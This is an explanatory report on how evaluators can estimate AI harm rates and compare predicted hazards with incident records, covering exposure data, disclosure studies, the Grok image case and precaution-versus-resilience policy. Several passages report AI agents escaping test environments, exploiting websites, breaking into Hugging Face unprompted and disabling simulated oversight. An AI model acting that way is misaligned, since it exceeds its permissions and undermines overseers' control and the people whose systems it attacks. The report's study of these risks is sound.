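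The six-phase rules classed the final phase, since March 2022, as "endemic and mitigated" because the risk was only moderately high and slightly declining. The researchers changed this to "endemic and unmitigated" because they knew of no measure that had lastingly reduced the risk. They conclude from the two cases that statistical models aren't enough to determine the phase, and that panels of experts should decide it using the models' results and their own knowledge of how people use the technology.

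Panels are a reasonable answer as long as they publish their reasoning, because headlines can mislead experts too. McGregor, who worked on the study, told a workshop in May 2026 that nowcasting was possible but "super hard". He presented a simpler approach, which is to assess separately whether a technology is becoming more harmful for a given amount of use and whether people are using it more. He said self-driving cars are becoming safer per mile and more common. Total crashes could still rise if mileage grows faster than safety improves.

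### What years without a disaster show

For the worst harms, such as an epidemic started with a model's help, the count may be zero. The 3/*n* rule used earlier for test conversations also applies, with *n* as the number of years without such an event.

After three years without a disaster, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about one disaster a year. Lowering the bound to one disaster a century would take 300 years without one.

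A quiet period also does little to settle disagreements between experts. In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, the average expert put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities at 21.5% over five years. If the risk is the same each year, that is about 4.7% a year, and the chance of three years without a catastrophe is about 86%. A sceptic who put the risk at 0.1% a year would put that chance at 99.7%. Three quiet years are therefore only slight evidence for the sceptic's view.

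The calculation assumes that the risk stays constant, which is doubtful when models improve every few months. If models have had the relevant ability for only the last six months, *n* is 0.5 and the bound rises to six disasters a year. The true rate is surely far lower, but the evidence for this has to come from other sources, such as the practical obstacles to making a weapon.

Evaluators can learn more from events that happen often enough to count. An agent could cause a disaster by escaping its test environment and then doing great damage. Agents escaped several times in 2026. In late October, for example, agents in a safety test by the company Trajectory Labs tried to exploit the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, according to the latest entry in the AI Incident Database. Evaluators could estimate how often agents escape by dividing the number of escapes by the number of test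 runs, but they would still have to judge how likely an escape is to end in disaster.

### The data developers would have to release

Deaths in commercial aviation have fallen 81-fold since 1970 for each mile a passenger flies, according to the AI Incident Database's *Defining an "AI Incident"*. Regulators can make that calculation because they know how far people fly. To calculate comparable rates for general-purpose AI, evaluators would need developers to publish at least:

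- the number of users and conversations each month, by model version, country and age group;
- how many conversations are very long, and how many users show signs of distress;
- the number of tasks that AI agents carry out, including in internal tests, and what the agents can access, such as the internet or a bank account;
- how much other companies use the model, by type of product;
- how many requests the safeguards block and how many accounts the developer bans for misuse.

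The breakdowns are as important as the totals. Suppose a chatbot has 200 million adult users and 3 million teenage users, with 40 serious incidents among the adults and 12 among the teenagers. The overall rate is about 0.26 incidents per million users, but the rate for teenagers is 4 per million, 20 times the adult rate of 0.2. A developer that published only its total number of users would hide this difference.

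The incidents and the exposure must also cover the same people and period, unlike the incidents from several states and the miles from California. Even the developer doesn't know how much people use a model that anyone can download. The number of downloads is a poor substitute for usage, for much the same reasons that GitHub stars are.

Even with exposure data, evaluators wouldn't know how many harms go unreported. Epidemiologists estimate unreported cases by comparing two separately compiled lists. Suppose a developer finds 60 incidents in its logs, journalists and families report 40, and 12 are on both lists. The developer's list includes 12 of the 40 public cases, or 30%. If it also includes 30% of all incidents, the total is about 60 / 0.3 = 200, and about 112 incidents are on neither list. Dramatic cases are probably more likely to appear on both lists, which would make the true total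 higher. Outsiders can't make this estimate unless the developer lets someone compare its list with the public one.

California requires every company that tests self-driving cars there to report its mileage, so no company is put at a disadvantage by being the only one to disclose. Regulators could likewise require all AI developers to report usage. If developers object that these figures are commercially sensitive, regulators could accept rounded figures where exact ones would reveal too much about a company's business.

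## Comparing the predicted hazards with the incident record

Evaluators can use incident databases to check whether the recorded harms are the ones people predicted, but not yet to measure how often AI causes harm for a given amount of use. Researchers have compared the recorded harms with developers' notes on their own models, academic risk frameworks, companies' warnings to investors, and a list of ways rules for AI might fail.

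### What developers and researchers write down

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compared two lists of risks, one from developers and one from researchers, with the 869 incidents that the AI Incident Database had recorded by January 2025. The developers' list came from 461,181 model cards collected from Hugging Face in July 2024. A model card is a short document in which a developer describes a model and its known limits. The researchers' list was the MIT AI Risk Repository, which then had 967 entries. GPT-4o sorted the developers' risks and the incidents into the repository's seven categories. On risks that people had already sorted, its category matched theirs 83% of the time.

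Most developers wrote very little about risk. Only 64,116 cards had a risk section, and about 85% of those sections contained no real information, usually because the developer had not replaced the template's placeholder text. The other 9,668 cards contained 37,401 mentions of risks, with many passages copied from one card to another.

Developers concentrated on problems they could see in their own tests. Bias and toxic output made up 44% of their mentions and technical failures another 37%, compared with 27% and 24% of incidents. They wrote much less about the other categories:

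| Type of risk | Developers' mentions | Researchers' entries | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone accounted for 15% of incidents. Rao and colleagues suggest that both groups overlook such misuse because it depends on human behaviour that is hard to foresee. They don't think the researchers were mistaken to focus on social and economic harm, because such harm builds up slowly and is less likely to make the news.

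Malicious use made up 17% of the researchers' entries, modestly below its 22% share of incidents, so "overlook" is too strong a word for them. A list also has to name a risk only once for an evaluator to test for it. And because the shares must add up to 100%, a developer who writes ten more sentences about bias lowers the share for fraud without knowing any less about fraud. The developers' 4% is harder to explain in these ways. But Hugging Face hosts models from hobbyists as well as large companies, so that figure is weak evidence about the lists that test teams at OpenAI or Google DeepMind use.

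The result also depends on which incidents the researchers count. In *RiskNet* (2026), a dataset of incidents from the news, 18.16% of incidents are in a category that combines cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, and 11.75% are in fraud. In Rao and colleagues' data, nearly all of the malicious use is fraud and disinformation, and almost none is cyberattacks or weapons. The difference may be because AI-assisted attacks became more common after January 2025, or because the two teams collected and sorted the news differently. An evaluator could therefore conclude that cyberattacks were a leading harm or that they had barely happened, depending on which dataset they used.

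### What companies tell investors

Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must tell investors about material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would probably consider important. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) examined whether these warnings covered the harms that later occurred. The study used 9,001 incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies. AI models sorted both into the 24 risk types of the MIT repository, and people checked samples of the results.

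Company filings from both before and after the event were available for 1,901 incidents. Companies mentioned the type of risk involved both times in 845 cases (44.5%) and neither time in 950 (50%). They added the risk only after the incident in 99 cases and dropped it in seven.

Coverage varied widely with the type of harm. The filings mentioned the right type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as false information from a chatbot, but for only 2% of harms to society as a whole, such as disinformation. They omitted it for 42% of fraud incidents. In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had warned investors about the type of risk that the chatbot's message represented, but not about harm to the supply of news.

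Allmendinger and colleagues think the pattern depends on who bears the losses. When a system fails, its maker can lose customers or be sued. When criminals run deepfake advertisements on a social network, the victims usually bear the loss, partly because the law largely shields platforms from liability for what others post. Damage to public debate rarely gives any one person a claim against the company.

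These filings are a poor guide to what evaluators list, because a company's safety staff may know about risks that its lawyers don't consider important to investors. The matching was also generous, since one general sentence about AI making mistakes could cover many different incidents. And the study excludes private companies such as OpenAI, which the databases link to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet. But the results show how a well-known harm can stay off an official list when the organisation that writes the list doesn't lose money from it.

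Companies have become more forthcoming about risks, and the share of incidents whose risk type they never mentioned fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But they seldom seem to learn from particular incidents. Only 23 of the 1,901 incidents led a company to revise an existing warning so that it named the technology, product or harm involved.

### Seven ways for rules to fail, and 26 incidents

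A much smaller comparison appears in an appendix to *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026), which tests how well AI models predict the effects of government policies. The comparison uses seven "pathways", which are ways that rules for AI can fail, rather than types of harm. In "foreign free-riding", for example, the developer that matters most is in a country where the rule doesn't apply. In "governance lag", the technology changes faster than regulators can respond.

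An AI model classified 26 reports from the AI Incident Database by these pathways, with "other" as an option. It labelled 19 of them "other". Those reports described harms from products, such as biased results, a car crash and a wrongful arrest. The remaining seven fell into only three pathways: foreign free-riding, weak enforcement, and the spread of models that anyone can download. None matched governance lag, the leak of a dangerous capability, rivalry between states or companies, or the dependence of many organisations on one system.

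Le and colleagues say that incident databases under-sample the four missing pathways, which appear in their collection of policies and historical cases. This is plausible, because reporters covering a faulty product are unlikely to discuss an arms race. But seven matches are too few to draw any conclusion about the missing pathways. If all seven pathways were equally common, a random sample of seven incidents would cover three or fewer pathways about 8% of the time, and any given pathway would be absent from 34% of such samples.

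The 19 rejected incidents are more informative because they suggest that a list designed around large-scale policy failures will miss most of the incidents in a database, even if every item on the list is a real danger.

### Seven types of harm compared

None of these studies covered what tests had found about each harm. The table compares test results with the strongest public evidence of real harm as of December 2026. The figures on virology, persuasion and voice cloning, and the survey on sexual images, come from Bengio and colleagues, who used evidence published before December 2025.

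| Harm | Test evidence | Strongest real-world evidence | Direction of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological attack | OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures, but a laboratory trial with beginners found no clear benefit | No publicly known mass-casualty attack with a model's help | Predicted but not observed |
| Cyberattack | Two OpenAI models solved AISI's hardest cyber range | A largely automated espionage campaign, and the breach of Hugging Face | Tests are ahead of recorded damage, but the gap is narrowing |
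| Loss of control | Models disabled simulated oversight in laboratory tests | Hundreds of OpenAI agents joined an attack that nobody had ordered | Early forms observed, but not the predicted catastrophe |
| Manipulation | AI shifted people's answers to trivia questions by 17 percentage points, compared with 9 for human persuaders | Influence campaigns whose content rarely spread widely | Tests are ahead of recorded effects |
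| Harm to mental health | Chatbots failed to respond properly to indirect signs of suicide risk in 52% of simulated cases | Deaths after long conversations, and patients whose psychosis worsened with chatbot use | Harm appeared before good tests did |
| Sexual images made without consent | Users can sometimes get round image generators' safeguards | 2.2% of people in a ten-country survey said someone had made such images of them; the Grok case | Observed at scale, but marginal in developers' frameworks |
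| Fraud | Listeners took cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time | Executives tricked into transferring millions; 15% of incidents in Rao and colleagues' data | Observed often, but rarely mentioned by developers |

Some of the Safety Report's conclusions went out of date within months. When it was published in February 2026, it said nobody had reported a real cyberattack that AI carried out from start to finish without people. It said such attacks remained limited because AI systems lost track of long tasks and failed to recover from simple errors. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone directing them. The breach shows what such models can do, but it isn't evidence that criminals are using them this way.

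It is still unclear how much AI has added to the number of cyberattacks. Companies have recorded more attacks of several kinds, but some of the increase may come from better detection.

Whether any incident counts as loss of control depends on the definition. Nothing in the public record, including the breach of Hugging Face, meets the definition used by Bengio and colleagues, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. But one reason for thinking the danger remote has weakened. The Safety Report cited evidence that the length of tasks AI agents could complete was doubling about every seven months. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months and finds that public models can now complete some tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours.

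Manipulation has been tested in more experiments than the other hazards, but the evidence that it has real-world effects is some of the weakest. In a study of 76,977 people, conversations with AI shifted opinions on policy by about 12 percentage points. Yet only about 1% of the social media content that moderators or others flagged as misleading was AI-generated. Bengio and colleagues suggest that persuasion may be harder outside the laboratory because distributing a message often costs more than writing it, and because people who see competing messages may be less affected by any one of them.

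These reasons apply mainly to mass campaigns. A chatbot that someone consults every day already has that person's attention, and they may hear no opposing view in the conversation. Bengio and colleagues report that people find AI more persuasive after longer and more personal interactions. If a chatbot gradually changed a user's views on medicine or politics, probably nobody would report it as an incident.

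The Safety Report found no clear evidence that chatbots cause any particular mental health condition. Clinical cases with chat logs and hospital records have since strengthened the evidence that chatbots can contribute to psychosis, but they don't show how often this happens.

### The Grok images of January 2026

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to edit photographs of women to show them in bikinis or underwear. Some of the photographs showed children. Grok posted many of the results publicly, often directly below the original picture.

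The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The estimate includes images that Grok made from a written description alone, so it doesn't show how many real people were affected. In January, X first limited Grok's image feature to paying subscribers, then said it would block sexualised edits of real people. Regulators in the UK and the EU opened investigations.

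This harm was foreseeable. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that 96% of deepfake videos are pornographic, and schools had already reported students using "nudify" apps to make sexual images of their classmates. Someone who wanted such an image previously had to find a suitable tool, but on X they could post a short request to the site's built-in chatbot, and everyone could see the result.

Testing only the model behind Grok would have shown that it could edit photographs to undress people, but not how many users would ask for this or how widely the pictures would spread. Evaluators needed to test the finished product. For example, they could have asked adult volunteers for photographs of themselves, then recorded how often Grok agreed to undress the volunteers and whether it posted the results publicly.

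The case also shows that a severe harm can fall outside a company's framework. xAI's detailed work on misuse concerned biological and chemical weapons, and California's threshold for catastrophic risk doesn't cover violations of rights on their own. The EU's Code fits what happened to the women much better, because the images could count as a serious incident if they breached laws that protect fundamental rights.

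### Why a predicted harm may not appear

An absence of incidents doesn't show that a prediction was wrong. The harm may be rare, the ability may be recent, safeguards may have prevented it, or the public may not know about it. Evaluators may also have overestimated the danger. For a biological attack, different observations would support each explanation:

| Explanation | What would support it |
|---|---|
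| Rare | Police occasionally find serious plots in which a model gave useful help, but very few people attempt one |
| Recent | Repeats of the same laboratory trial show larger benefits with each generation of models |
| Prevented | Blocked requests lead investigators to real plots, or plotters switch to models without safeguards |
| Hidden | Court cases, seized computers or declassified files later reveal AI's role in an attack or a near miss |
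| Overestimated | Capable teams with unrestricted models and plenty of time still fail at harmless versions of the hardest steps |

Failed plots are especially useful for working out whether attacks haven't happened because models give little real help or because other obstacles prevented them. As an invented example, suppose police find ten groups over five years that tried and failed to make a biological weapon with a model's help. If eight had a workable plan but couldn't obtain the materials, the model gave real help and physical obstacles prevented the attacks. If eight failed because the model's instructions were wrong, the tests had overestimated the danger. Neither case includes an attack, but easier access to materials would be likely to lead to a disaster only in the first.

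Open-weight models offer another comparison, because users can remove their safeguards. If developers' safeguards are the main obstacle to attacks, successful attacks should become more common once equally capable models are free to download. If several years pass without any change, those safeguards were probably not the main obstacle. Other defences complicate this comparison because they work whichever model an attacker uses. For example, companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences.

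Safeguards on chatbots also can't explain why there are no known attacks using specialised biology software. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3% had any safeguards. The expertise needed to use these tools well may explain the lack of known attacks, but developers are adding chat interfaces that make them easier to use.

The public might be slow to learn of a hidden attempt to build a weapon with AI. Data on weapons programmes is often classified, and researchers who study how AI could help such programmes risk breaking security laws or international treaties. Governments could help by telling a small group of cleared evaluators how often foiled plots involve AI models, even if the details stayed secret.

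The most likely explanation differs from harm to harm. The earlier lack of escaped agents is probably due largely to AI systems having been less capable until recently. Investigators often can't see which tools cyberattackers used, so some AI-assisted attacks surely go unrecognised. For manipulation, overestimation is a serious possibility because experiments measure people's views in an artificial setting. Researchers could test for this by following people who encounter AI arguments alongside the usual competing messages. In one experiment, though, conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 16.5 percentage points, and the effect persisted two months later.

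Evaluators should write down which explanation they favour, and what evidence would change their minds, before the next year's incidents are known. Otherwise a developer can credit its safeguards for any year with few incidents, and a sceptic can cite the same year as proof that the safeguards were unnecessary.

### Why an observed harm may be missing from the lists

Harms spread thinly over many people, such as fraud, are easy to leave out because no single incident comes near a threshold for severe harm. Victims and companies are also often too embarrassed to report AI-enabled fraud, so the total is hard to establish.

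Other harms come from ordinary use, without an attacker or a malfunction. In a study that Bengio and colleagues describe, clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI had fallen by 6% three months after they began using it. A standard test would measure how accurately the AI finds tumours, and the AI might score very well. To find this harm, evaluators would also have to test the clinicians without the AI. Emotional dependence on a chatbot can similarly build up unnoticed.

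The harm may also depend on the product, which the model's developer might never see. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies had already disclosed the relevant type of risk in 58% of incidents where they had supplied the AI system to others, compared with 24% where they had only used someone else's system. The supplier knows more about how the system fails and the company using it knows more about the people it could hurt, so both can fail to list a hazard unless they share that information.

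Evaluators can find some of these gaps by comparing their tests with past incidents. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) collects AI agents' failures and records how each one happened, including failures that involved no attacker. If the incidents included agents deleting files by mistake, for example, but every test involved a criminal giving the agent malicious instructions, an evaluator would know to add tests with ordinary instructions and valuable files. But this method can't reveal a failure that nobody has yet seen.

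### Whether to act before there is proof

Governments have to decide what to do while these gaps remain, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may adopt rules that don't work or even do harm, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, people may suffer harms that earlier rules would have prevented. The Safety Report describes this problem without recommending a policy.

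Fast progress makes the dilemma worse because evidence can be out of date by the time officials read it. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explain in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that one report a year was not enough, so they had to publish an update between the first and second annual reports.

The argument for precaution is that some harms would be irreversible and might come without a smaller disaster as a warning. Years without a disaster are weak evidence of how likely rare disasters are, so governments that wait take on more risk without learning much. They also lose options, because nobody can recall an open-weight model after people have downloaded it.

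Critics can reply that precautions also harm people. The abilities that help criminals break into a network also help its owners find and repair flaws. If a hospital's security team can't get answers from a model with strong safeguards while criminals use an open-weight one, the precaution has made the hospital less safe. People can also imagine far more disasters than governments can afford to prevent. Supporters of precaution can answer much of this objection by preferring measures that are cheap and easy to reverse, such as giving vetted security teams fuller access than the general public. Their answer is weaker when only an expensive measure would work and the probability of harm is unknown.

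**Transparency first** is a middle position. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues for starting with transparency laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Governments could later use what developers disclose to write stricter rules. He warns that laws with too many detailed requirements can become "safety theater".

Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* calls this approach dangerously naive given Amodei's own forecast that "powerful AI" is only one or two years away. Governments may not have time to pass one law, study the results and then pass another. Amodei's best defence is that urgency doesn't help legislators identify requirements that would work, and a bad law can be hard to remove. But transparency laws can inform later rules only if they cover events like the breach of Hugging Face, which the state laws may not. Broader reporting duties would make Amodei's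 approach more convincing.

Some people doubt that governments can predict the worst dangers well enough to regulate them directly. They want to address documented harms and build resilience first. Resilience is society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. For example, hospitals can keep offline copies of their records, and banks can delay unusual payments.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue for resilience in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They accept that AI is transformative and that its abilities will keep improving quickly. But they expect its effects to depend more on how fast people and organisations change, and they call resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. Resilience has the major advantage of working under many different forecasts. For example, a hospital with good backups is safer from criminals, whether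 or not they use AI, and from escaped AI agents.

There is a similar practical argument for starting with harms that have already happened. Governments can identify the victims of fraud or sexual deepfakes, try a remedy and measure whether it works, which they can't do for a catastrophe that has never occurred.

The main objection is that resilience has limits. Deaths in an epidemic can't be reversed the way a bank can refund a scam victim. Replacing old software in thousands of hospitals could take years, while models improve every few months. Supporters can answer that controls on models will sometimes fail too, because many developers in many countries build them and some release models that anyone can modify. When those controls fail, society has to rely on the resilience it has already built.

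*Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025) sets out measures that suit both sides of this dispute, those who expect AI to surpass humans within a few years and those who expect slower change. The measures would prevent AI from controlling critical systems on its own or improving itself without monitoring. They would also require developers to be transparent, have independent auditors check developers, and help governments track AI progress. Governments can adopt these measures without first agreeing on the probability of a catastrophe.

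How long a government should wait before acting depends on what it would learn by waiting and whether the harm could be undone. With scams, it could try two kinds of warning in different regions and have useful results within months. With biological attacks, it would learn little by waiting, and the first successful one could kill thousands of people. A government could therefore reasonably ask for trial results before requiring a new scam warning in every banking app, but require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders now.
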